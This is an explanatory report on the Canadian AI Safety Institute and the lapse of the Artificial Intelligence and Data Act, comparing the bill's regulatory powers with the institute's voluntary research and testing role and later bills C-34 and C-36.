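# The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Death of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

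## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have done, and how it died

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, was a proposed Canadian law on commercial AI systems. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government tabled it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, after two acts on consumer privacy. On 12 November 2024, while the bill was still in committee, the government launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and has no legal powers over the companies that build it. On 6 January 2025, Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament at Trudeau's request. This ended the parliamentary session, and Bill C-27 died because it had not passed.

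Canada Gazette's *Proclamation Proroguing Parliament to March 24, 2025* (2025) is dated 6 January, and the official record of the bill, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, shows the session ending the same day. *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, an article by the law firm McInnes Cooper on the legal site Mondaq, gives the date of prorogation as 5 January.

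### What the 2022 text required

AIDA would have applied to anyone in the private sector who, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, designed or developed an AI system, made one available, managed its operations, or processed data about human activity to build one. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the act exempted federal government institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. Its broad definition of an AI system, as quoted by the law firm AHBL, included "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique".

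The bill's main duties concerned "high-impact systems". Under the bill, a company first had to determine whether its system met the criteria for one. If it did, the company had to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and of biased output (output that discriminates, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits), and monitor whether those measures worked. It had to keep records of those measures and of its reasons for classifying the system as it did, and publish a plain-language description of the system's use, outputs and safeguards. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

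The act defined "harm" only as harm to individuals, which the Library of Parliament summary lists as physical or psychological injury, property damage and financial loss. This definition did not clearly cover damage to communities or public life. The law firm Gowling WLG found in *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024) that harms from AI, including collective harms, were the most common topic of the committee's study and came up in 65% of its meetings.

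The minister would have enforced the act. The minister could demand a company's records and, with reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken one of its duties, order an audit at the company's expense. The minister could then order the company to fix any problems the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it or offering it to others. Any of these orders would have the force of a court order once the minister filed it in the Federal Court.

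Fines were a matter for the criminal courts, and there were two tiers. The lower one covered breaches of the duties above, as well as obstructing or misleading the minister. The upper one covered graver conduct: building or using a system with personal information that the developer knew or believed came from an offence, releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm (or being reckless about it) where the harm then followed, and releasing one with intent to defraud the public where heavy economic loss followed. The maximums, in Canadian dollars, were these:

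| Offence | Company, on indictment | Company, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of duties, or obstruction | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenues | The greater of $5 million and 2% | A fine at the court's discretion on indictment; $50,000 on summary conviction |
| Graver offences | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenues | The greater of $20 million and 4% | A fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both, on indictment; $100,000, up to two years less a day, or both, on summary conviction |

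Much of this depended on regulations that nobody had yet written. The federal cabinet would decide later what made a system high-impact, what counted as material harm, who could act as an auditor, and whether there would be administrative penalties short of prosecution. It would also choose the dates on which the act came into force. *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the government's guide to the bill, called the framework "the first step towards a new regulatory system". Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of the committee, told witnesses at a hearing that two years of consultation would precede the regulations, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. On that timetable, even if the bill had passed in January 2025, there would probably have been no working rules for high-impact systems before 2027.

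### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023), the department that sponsored the bill, sent the House of Commons industry committee a long set of amendments to AIDA. Its minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wrote in the covering letter that the most consistent feedback had been a request for more clarity.

The largest gain in clarity was a list. In place of criteria to follow later, the amended act would have had a schedule of seven classes of use, and a system would have counted as high-impact if one of its intended uses fell within a class:

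- decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination;
- decisions about whether a person gets a service, of what type, at what cost and with what priority;
- biometric identification, except to authenticate a person who consents, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other law already covered;
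- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them;
- assistance to police in law enforcement.

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes after weighing the severity and extent of the possible effects, including effects on human rights. The classes for courts and police covered some government use indirectly, because public bodies were exempt but the companies that sold them such systems were not.

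General-purpose systems are closer to the advanced models that the institute studies, and the 2022 text had no separate rules for them. The amendments defined such a system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including purposes that its developers had not contemplated. That fits the large models behind chatbots, though the test was breadth of use and took no account of how capable a model was. Before first putting such a system on the market, a company would have had to:

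- establish measures on the data used to develop it;
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- put mitigation measures in place and test whether they worked;
- build in features for human oversight;
- write a plain-language account of the system's capabilities, limits and risks;
- make best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with free software if need be;
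- have a qualified third party assess its compliance with all of this.

After a system's release, the bill required its operator to keep people overseeing it and to keep testing its safeguards. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were failing, had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards, and file a report with the AI and Data Commissioner, the official who was to help enforce the act.

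The amendments required much more than the original bill. A mandatory outside assessment before release, enforced by fines, would have been a real constraint on developers of advanced models, although regulations were still needed to define what the assessment involved and who could carry it out. Companies doing research would not have had to show compliance until they put a system on the market or into use.

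### A regulator inside the industry department

Under the 2022 text, the minister could designate a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate to that person any power except making regulations. The Commissioner would therefore have had as much authority as the minister chose to delegate, and would have worked in a department that also helps Canadian industry grow. Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, geographers at McGill University, made this one of their main objections in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025). They argued that a body which both promotes and regulates an industry tends to favour promotion, and cited the precedent of nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends independence in judging safety. McInnes Cooper was concerned about credibility and wanted an officer who answered to Parliament, as the Privacy Commissioner does.

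ISED acknowledged the complaint, including the conflict of interest, and partly addressed it. The amendments would have given investigative powers directly to the Commissioner, who could have entered business premises, copied data, tested AI systems and compelled information. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner would have had to refuse and give written reasons. But the Commissioner would still have sat within ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order businesses to fix problems or stop what they were doing. One clause also provided that the minister would exercise the Commissioner's powers if no Commissioner had been designated, so an unwilling minister could apparently have left the post empty. Judging by the text alone, I think the critics had the better argument, because the amendments protected the Commissioner's individual decisions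 far better than they protected the office.

### The objections to the bill, and the government's reply

The amendments most directly addressed the objection that the Act was vague. In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025), Blair Attard-Frost, an AI governance researcher at the University of Toronto, granted that they made the scope and duties more specific but called them too little, too late. She quotes a brief from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, which still saw "a deeply flawed legislative framework" after the changes.

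Some of McInnes Cooper's criticisms fit the 2022 text better than the amended one. The firm objected that AIDA would burden basic research, which the amendments had largely excluded from the bill. It also objected that the bill automatically deemed general-purpose generative AI high-risk, but under the amendments general-purpose systems had their own duties and could also qualify as high-risk. The amendments did less to address the firm's constitutional objection. Ottawa was relying on its power over international and interprovincial trade, and the firm read the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on the federal Impact Assessment Act as a warning that stating such a purpose in a bill does not create the jurisdiction.

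The dispute over consultation was more bitter. Brandusescu and Sieber report that ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it, and that nine of the more than 300 invitation-only meetings held afterwards on Bill C-27 were with civil society. Labour organisations complained that the act did nothing for workers. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, told the committee that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted them on the draft. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* carried the same warning.

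Turnbull responded by citing 86 witnesses, 20 committee meetings and 59 briefs so far, besides the department's 300 meetings and the two years of consultation still to come. Those figures show that consultation took place, but they do little to answer the complaints about who got a meeting and about timing, since most of it happened after the government had drafted the bill. Champagne argued for pressing on, writing to the committee that without AIDA, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years" and the uncertainty would deter investors.

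### Two and a half years in Parliament

The bill moved slowly. After its introduction on 16 June 2022, the House of Commons debated it at six sittings over ten months. It passed second reading on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The industry committee took it up five months later, on 26 September, and heard witnesses until 14 February 2024. Attard-Frost counts 137 witnesses and 113 briefs, while Gowling WLG counts only 69 witnesses. The study covered all of Bill C-27, so not all the witnesses came to talk about AI.

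On 8 April 2024 the committee began its clause-by-clause review, the stage at which members vote on amendments. AIDA was clause 39. The committee last worked on the bill on 26 September 2024, when it was still on clause 2, which contained the main privacy act. Members had not settled who should impose penalties for breaches of privacy. The government wanted a new tribunal to impose them, but a Conservative amendment would have given that power to the Privacy Commissioner. The committee therefore never reached AIDA, and the amendments of November 2023 never became part of the bill.

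That last meeting illustrates the slow pace. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the chair, Joël Lightbound, told the department's officials that he had "little hope" anyone would ask them anything. Members began with a motion about documents from a green-technology fund, returned briefly to clause 2, and then turned to electric-vehicle batteries. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for that day also record a motion by the Conservative Rick Perkins, who accused Liberal members of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings and the minister, Champagne, of leaving the bill idle for a year before that. Perkins also said in the motion that Champagne had blamed the opposition. The motion was withdrawn by unanimous consent, and the committee agreed instead to ask the minister to be more careful in his public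 remarks about its work.

Three days earlier, according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024), members had agreed to return to the bill on 21 October "unless otherwise determined by the committee". They did not return to it, and on 21 November, nine days after the institute's launch, the committee confirmed that its study would stay paused until at least February 2025. National Magazine's *Death on the order paper* attributes the small number of bills passed that autumn to a Conservative filibuster over a separate demand for documents.

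The bill had already stopped moving when prorogation killed it. Brandusescu and Sieber blame AIDA's own defects for the delay, and Attard-Frost largely agrees. The committee's record only partly supports this view. Objections to AIDA took up much of the hearings and forced the government to rewrite it, but the review stalled on a clause about privacy penalties. Gowling WLG (2025) puts more weight on the decision to bundle AI with privacy, and notes that members discussed splitting the bill without reaching a consensus. A split might have given AIDA a quicker hearing, but it would not have guaranteed a majority, because the parties were divided over AIDA as well.

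Torys' *Parliament is prorogued. What happens next?* (2025) explains that when Parliament is prorogued, committees lose their power to act and bills without Royal Assent lapse, but the House can vote in a new session to restore a bill at the stage it had reached. The Liberals needed opposition votes to do this, and CTV News' *With the House of Commons prorogued, some key Liberal legislation may not* reported that the opposition parties were trying to bring the government down. Bill C-27 was not restored, and the government returned to privacy reform with a new bill, C-36, in June 2026.

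## What the institute can do without legal powers

A regulator enforces rules and can punish companies that break them. A safety institute funds research, tests models and publishes guidance, and leaves others to act on the results. Both might run the same test on the same model, but a regulator can require the developer to allow the test and make changes afterwards. An institute needs the developer's consent to see anything that is not already public, and it can only recommend changes.

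By this definition, CAISI does none of a regulator's work. According to its web page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, it conducts and funds research, runs joint tests with foreign counterparts, and advises developers, users and the public. It comes closest to making rules when it works with other countries' institutes on international safety standards, but a standard binds a company only if a law or a contract adopts it.

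### A small office and two research streams

The institute is an office inside ISED that sets the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while other organisations do most of the research. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024), the launch press release, put the institute's initial budget at C$50 million over five years, out of a C$2.4 billion package for AI in the 2024 federal budget. A further C$50 million followed in June 2026.

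More than half of the original money, C$27 million, went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that also runs the national AI strategy. Researchers propose the projects in this stream. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), the programme is guided by a council of experts, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). The council used the international scientific report on AI safety, led by Mila's founder, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, as its starting point for choosing topics.

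The government chooses the projects in the other stream, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries them out. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in the House of Commons, lists 13 of them, on subjects such as deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. It also lists ten short projects in the CIFAR stream, announced in June 2025, and two longer ones launched that November. One of the longer projects deals with AI-generated material entering the justice system, and the other with models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others.

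No statute appears to have created the institute or given it powers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), written two weeks after the launch, describes a budget decision and two agreements: a contribution agreement, which attaches conditions to federal funding, with CIFAR, and a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council. These agreements divide money and work between the government and its research partners but cannot oblige an AI company to do anything. The government of the day could also redirect or close an office of this kind without repealing a law.

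### Access to models depends on consent

*Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the institute's mandate included testing models. But a senior official, speaking anonymously, told Hemmadi that Ottawa was still working out which risks to check for and whether to seek access to models before their release. Access before release matters because the developer can still fix a model or hold it back before it harms the public.

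Melika Carroll, who handled government affairs at Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models, told Hemmadi that testing costs startups time and resources. She said they would be more likely to take part if the evaluation covered issues their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. That is reasonable commercially, but it shows a weakness of voluntary testing, since a developer that can refuse to take part has some influence over what the institute examines.

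Cohere is the only developer publicly known to have an agreement with the institute. In June 2025 the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the federal government that included research with the institute on AI's practical risks and better safeguards for models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Public accounts of the memorandum do not mention any right for the institute to test Cohere's models before release.

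The company signed another memorandum with Ottawa that August, and the two are easily confused. Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the August agreement as a way to explore using AI in the public service and to build up Canada's AI exports. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* adds that it is non-binding. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools* (2025) reports that a spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the AI minister, mentioned "potential future testing or evaluation of its tools". In context, she seems to have meant trying out products that the government might use rather than looking for dangerous capabilities.

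The government also has an interest in Cohere's success. It had already put C$240 million into the company for computing capacity, and it hoped that public-sector use would help Cohere sell abroad. If the institute found a serious fault in a Cohere model, it would be reporting on a firm that the government finances and promotes. Critics of AIDA saw much the same conflict of interest in putting the AI and Data Commissioner inside ISED.

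Canada can also learn about models through foreign institutes, above all the UK's AI Security Institute. The two countries first agreed to cooperate in May 2024. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, they agreed to share testing expertise and computing resources and to make staff exchanges easier. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will use the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels for sensitive reporting. The governments committed only to "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They had promised to help with staff exchanges more than two years earlier, so progress there looks slow.

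This route also depends on developers' consent. Eight major developers agreed in November 2023 to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but Hemmadi reported a year later that the institute had had trouble getting access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two American companies might not give the UK institute their new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. When a developer refuses, the UK institute has no test results to share with Canada. Canada also has an agreement with Australia, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources). It provides for joint work on testing tools and methods, which is useful but does not give Canada access to models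 that developers withhold.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public agreement under which a foreign developer gives the Canadian institute models to test. The US institute announced understandings with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The nearest Canadian equivalent is a political declaration. Nichols (2026) reported in November, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, that Canada had signed it with other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The declaration is not a testing agreement, though it may make one easier to negotiate.

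### What the institute has published

The institute has done its published testing jointly with foreign counterparts. According to the 2025 ministerial briefing, they released model test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools together at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institute also contributed the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu work to multilingual model evaluations led by Singapore and the UK. It leads the international network's research on AI-generated content with Australia, and the network published a research agenda on the subject in July 2025.

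The institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, twenty months after the launch. The post gives evaluators advice on what to disclose about their tests so that readers can understand and trust the results. That month, the institute's web page listed no evaluation of a named model that the institute had carried out alone. It may have done tests that it shared only within government or with its partners, but Canadians could have learned little from its own publications about whether a particular chatbot was safe.

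### The bill and the institute compared

The table sets the institute beside AIDA as the amendments of November 2023 would have left it.

| Function | AIDA, as amended | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Companies assess their own systems; outside assessors check general-purpose ones; the Commissioner can test a system during an audit | Funds and conducts research; tests models that are public or that others agree to share |
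| Set duties | Yes, in the act and in cabinet regulations | No; publishes guidance |
| Demand information | Yes, by order of the Commissioner, including confidential business information | No; can ask |
| Order a change | Yes; the minister can order a company to fix a breach or, in some cases, to stop using a system | No; can recommend |
| Penalise | Yes, through prosecution and fines | No |
| Inform the public | Companies describe their systems; the minister can publish warnings; the Commissioner reports each year | Publishes research, joint test results and advice |

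The institute has a real role only in identifying risks and informing the public. It can, for example, pay university researchers to study a danger that no company has an incentive to investigate, which the bill did not provide for. The bill's advantage was that it would have produced information about particular products. BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm, noted that it would have let the minister publish information about a system believed to pose a serious risk of imminent harm. The institute can also warn the public, but only about what it has been able to find out.

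The Commissioner's office would also have overlapped somewhat with the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide to the amendments described plans for the office to become a centre of expertise that tracked emerging risks and supported other regulators. If the bill had passed, the department might have had two groups of AI specialists, only one of them with legal powers.

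### A hiring system that nobody assessed

Suppose a company with C$2 billion in global revenue builds software to rank job applicants and uses it across Canada without assessing its risks. The amended bill's first class of high-impact systems included recruitment, so the software would have qualified. As its operator, the company would have had to assess and mitigate its risks, maintain human oversight and give users a way to comment on its performance. If the company also sold the software to other employers, it would have had to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use before the first sale.

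The Commissioner could have ordered the company to hand over its assessment of whether the system was high-impact, and would then have had to state in writing whether that assessment was right. The Commissioner could also have audited the company and tested the software, given reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken its duties. The minister could then have ordered the company to fix the problem, or to stop using the system if a fix was impossible.

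A prosecution could have followed. For a company of this size, the maximum fine on indictment would have been 3% of gross global revenue in the previous financial year, which comes to C$60 million. On summary conviction, the less serious procedure, it would have been 2%, or C$40 million. A court could have imposed far less, but C$60 million is more than the institute's original five-year budget.

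The institute could fund a study of bias in hiring software, ask the National Research Council to develop a benchmark for it, or publish advice for employers. It could also ask a company for permission to test its software. If the company agreed and the test showed that the software marked down older applicants, the institute could recommend changes, but the company could ignore them.

ISED acknowledged in its guide that the Canadian Human Rights Act and federal privacy law already covered the listed uses to some degree, so a rejected applicant might have grounds for a complaint, but would first have to suspect the software. The department wanted duties that applied in advance because AI systems could have "pervasive but hidden effects" on groups that have long faced discrimination.

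### A developer that refuses a test

The developer of an advanced chatbot can decline to give the institute a new model before release, and AIDA would have changed this less than one might expect. The amended bill required an outside assessment before a general-purpose system went on the market, but it did not require the developer to give the model to the government. The Commissioner could have ordered an audit if a breach had occurred or was likely, which might have covered some models shortly before release, but declining a voluntary test would not in itself have been a breach.

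The difference would have been clearer after release. If the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had skipped the assessment or failed to put safeguards in place, the developer would have had to assist with an audit and provide the information the Commissioner ordered, even if commercially confidential. The Commissioner could have filed the order in the Federal Court, and obstruction would have been an offence.

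If a developer refuses to give the institute access to a model, the institute cannot force it to. The institute can test the public version, much as an outside researcher would, or ask a partner institute what it has found. It could also announce the refusal, but that may make other developers less willing to cooperate.

### What the bill's death changed

The institute had no legal powers before Bill C-27 died, but with the bill's death it lost the prospect of a regulator that could act on its findings. The bill did not create a formal link between the two, and the government had drafted the amendments a year before the institute opened. Still, a test by the institute might have given the Commissioner the reasonable grounds needed for an audit, and its research could have helped cabinet write the regulations.

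Under the bill, operators would have sent the Commissioner incident reports, including reports of near misses in which luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm. These would have been valuable evidence for the institute, which studies how AI systems fail, if the Commissioner had been able to share them. Without the bill, the institute has to learn of such failures from companies that volunteer the information, from its partners, or from the news.

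## Whether the government offered the institute in place of a law

Calling the institute a substitute for AIDA could mean that the government designed it as one, that ministers presented it as one, or that it became one by default because no other law followed. Budget papers are evidence against the claim about design, and press releases and ministerial briefings are mostly evidence against the claim about presentation. Policy since January 2025 partly supports the claim about default.

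### The same budget paid for the institute and the enforcer

Trudeau announced the institute on 7 April 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package. He also promised C$5.1 million to the Office of the AI and Data Commissioner for "strengthening enforcement" of AIDA (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The wording was odd because AIDA had not passed and so could not be enforced.

The Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024), tabled nine days later, lists the two items next to each other under the heading "Safe and Responsible Use of AI". The institute would get C$50 million over five years, starting in 2024-25, and the Commissioner's office would get C$5.1 million in 2025-26 to "begin enforcing" the act. So the government planned to have both, and the Commissioner's funding for that year was about half the institute's yearly average.

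The timing was optimistic, because the 2025-26 fiscal year began in April 2025, well before the promised two years of consultation on the regulations could have ended. The money could have paid for hiring staff and setting up the office, but the staff would have had little to enforce.

The institute and the amended bill also had the same sponsor. The Logic, a business news site, reported that Champagne signalled at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 that he was considering an institute like the ones Britain and the United States had announced there. Bengio soon backed the idea. Later that month Champagne sent the industry committee his long list of amendments to AIDA, which his department would have had little reason to prepare if he wanted the institute as a way to avoid legislating.

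The institute needed only money and a few agreements, while the Commissioner's office needed an act of Parliament, so if the bill failed, the institute would exist without the Commissioner's office. The institute opened in November 2024, the week before the international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, where Canada co-led one of the network's research tracks. That meeting is a simpler explanation for the launch date than an attempt to replace the bill, which was stuck by then.

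### The stopgap was a voluntary code

The stopgap that the government announced for the years before AIDA took effect was the voluntary code of conduct of September 2023, not the institute. ISED consulted on the code that summer, after the release of ChatGPT had raised concern about generative AI. Developers who sign it promise to assess the foreseeable harms of their systems, test for bias and security weaknesses, and keep a database of reported incidents. If a system is available to the public, its developer also promises to have outside auditors examine it before release and to provide a free way to detect the content it generates. In November 2023, Champagne's amendments included many of the same measures, with penalties attached.

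Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada described its voluntary code as an interim measure until AIDA took effect, but it does not appear to have described the institute in similar terms. In November 2023, the department's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* described its measures as ones to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a departmental briefing for Champagne dated 1 November 2024, eleven days before the institute's launch, called the code "a critical bridge" to the act's coming into force.

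ISED has since removed the reference to AIDA from the code. The OECD's entry for the code, *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025), still had the old wording in July 2025, six months after the bill died. By June 2026, the department asked organizations to apply the measures but mentioned no future law on its own page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The page lists 46 signatories, including Cohere, IBM and Mastercard, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

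Solomon intends to keep the code to encourage a corporate culture of responsibility, according to *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026). The code, which began as a temporary measure until AIDA became law, has therefore outlasted the bill. It is closer to a substitute for AIDA than the institute is, because its voluntary commitments are roughly what the bill would have required of companies.

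### How ministers and officials described the institute

The launch press release mentions AIDA twice. In it, the Government of Canada lists the bill, the voluntary code and the institute as parts of the same strategy, and says the institute "complements" the other two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ministers presented the institute as a replacement for the bill. However, the release made the bill's prospects look better than they were by omitting that the committee had not worked on it for nearly seven weeks.

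The release named the bill and the code as parts of a "broader strategy". In a ministerial briefing note on the institute dated 25 November 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada repeated that phrase but left out the bill and the code. The department's September 2025 note, which it later updated, also used the phrase and did not mention AIDA or any law that might replace it.

The absence of AIDA from these notes is weak evidence that the government offered the institute in place of a law. Each note covers one subject, and AIDA may well have had its own. In November 2024 the bill was still before Parliament, and the department's note on the voluntary code from that month treated it as a law on its way. By September 2025 there was no bill to mention.

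The notes show that the department thought a minister could answer a question about AI risk by talking only about research. The 2024 note contains a suggested answer in case an opponent asks how the institute will help to mitigate the risks of adopting AI. The answer covers better knowledge of the risks, new measures to reduce them, and work with other countries' institutes, but not who would make companies adopt those measures.

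A later briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), comes closer to rewriting the history. Its list of AI measures from the 2024 budget includes every item in Trudeau's announcement except the C$5.1 million for the Commissioner. The omission may be innocent, because without AIDA the office had nothing to enforce, but someone relying on this list alone would think the institute was the budget's only AI safety measure. Even so, the briefing does not offer the institute in place of legislation, since it names existing laws that apply to AI and promises new ones on privacy and online safety.

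### Solomon drops the bill

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister and won the April 2025 election, made Solomon Canada's first AI minister. That June, Solomon ruled out reintroducing AIDA wholesale but left room for parts of it, according to *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* (Hemmadi, 2025). He was working on an updated "regulatory framework" that would also cover copyright, and he promised to consult before introducing new rules. He told a Toronto audience that Canada could not regulate alone and stifle innovation, but that "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West".

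Pressure from abroad also favoured lighter regulation. Hemmadi noted that several governments had shifted from writing rules for AI to encouraging its adoption, and that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that imposed new requirements on American technology firms.

People often sum up Solomon's policy as "light, tight and right". Carole Piovesan, managing partner of INQ Law, quoted the phrase from memory before a Commons committee, according to openparliament.ca, and took it to mean regulation "in a tailored and focused manner". She had taken part in the AIDA consultations and recalled significant concerns about a single law applying in every context. On her reading, the minister objected more to AIDA's breadth than to regulation itself.

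Solomon also told a committee that existing privacy law was "not a void", though it needed updating. The Bloc Québécois member Maxime Blanchette-Joncas then asked him to name the act that governs AI, and said he knew of none. Solomon answered that the government had not tabled the legislation yet, according to openparliament.ca. The legislation, which he tabled in June 2026, was a privacy bill.

### The strategy of June 2026

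On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a national AI strategy called AI for All, after a consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits a further C$50 million to the institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". This would double the institute's original budget and give it more of the kind of work it did little of in its first twenty months.

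The strategy also promises work on watermarking AI-generated content and a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. Certification might give companies a commercial reason to have their systems checked. The strategy does not make it compulsory, whereas the amended AIDA would have required outside assessments of general-purpose systems.

The strategy promises a new consumer privacy law and online safety laws, but no successor to AIDA. In *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the law firm DLA Piper read the strategy as a signal that the government would deal with AI risks through targeted laws rather than a separate AI act.

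The problems the strategy describes go beyond the laws it lists. It warns that AI will make "consequential decisions about Canadians' lives in hiring, lending, healthcare, and public services", a list close to AIDA's high-impact uses. It also says that monitoring and reporting AI incidents can help people judge which systems are safe. But its actions on safety include no duty to assess a hiring or lending system before using it, or to report an incident.

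In the launch announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada again named both the institute and the new laws as ways of building trust in AI. As in 2024, the government presented the institute as an addition to legislation, but that legislation had become much narrower.

### Bills C-34 and C-36

Solomon told Osman he was "extremely confident" in four bills, which would together "protect children, protect personal information and protect privacy". One would ban deepfakes in elections, and another would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The other two, C-34 and C-36, would create a regulator.

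Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers social media and AI chatbots. Marc Miller, the minister for culture and identity, is steering it through Parliament. Operators would have to take adequate measures against the risk that users encounter seven categories of harmful content, according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. A new Digital Safety Commission would check their compliance through safety plans, demands for information, inspections and investigations.

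Bill C-34 is a real change for chatbots. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, describes it as among the first Canadian statutes to impose safety duties directly on chatbot operators. It gives the maximum penalty as the greater of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue, or the greater of C$20 million and 5% for offences. The bill also overlaps with AIDA's class of systems that moderate or rank content on online platforms.

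According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would issue guidelines on when a service should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously harm another person. These reports would concern dangerous users, whereas AIDA's incident reports would have concerned failures of the system itself, which are the kind of problem the institute studies.

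Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for the private sector. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that it "contains no equivalent AI legislation" to AIDA. The bill does keep a duty from the privacy part of Bill C-27. An organization that uses an automated system to make or support a decision with legal or similarly significant effects would have to explain the decision to the person concerned. The organization would also have to describe its use of such systems in its privacy policy.

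Suppose a lender's software rejects loan applicants from one neighbourhood more often than it should. Under C-36, a rejected applicant could get an explanation of her own result, but she would find it hard to discover a pattern across thousands of applications. The amended AIDA would have classed the software as high-impact, because it helped decide who received a service, and required measures to assess and mitigate its bias. Under C-36, the regulator might eventually discover the bias if enough applicants complained and it investigated, but only after the software had turned people down.

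The two bills share a regulator. C-36 would rename C-34's commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and add privacy to its work, according to Fasken (2026), another law firm. The commission would include a Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner and take over powers that now belong to the federal Privacy Commissioner, as BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* reported. Hicks Morley (2026) says that under C-36 it could issue binding orders and penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and that the worst offences would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5%. AIDA would have set the same maximums for companies convicted on indictment.

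In some ways this regulator would be better than the one AIDA proposed. Gowling WLG describes it as independent, which answers the complaint that AIDA's Commissioner would have worked inside the industry department. It could also impose penalties itself, while AIDA left fines to the criminal courts. According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), Solomon called it "a regulator with teeth" and spoke of "billions of dollars in fines". A 3% penalty reaches C$1 billion only for a company with more than C$33 billion in revenue, so that threat applies mainly to the largest technology companies.

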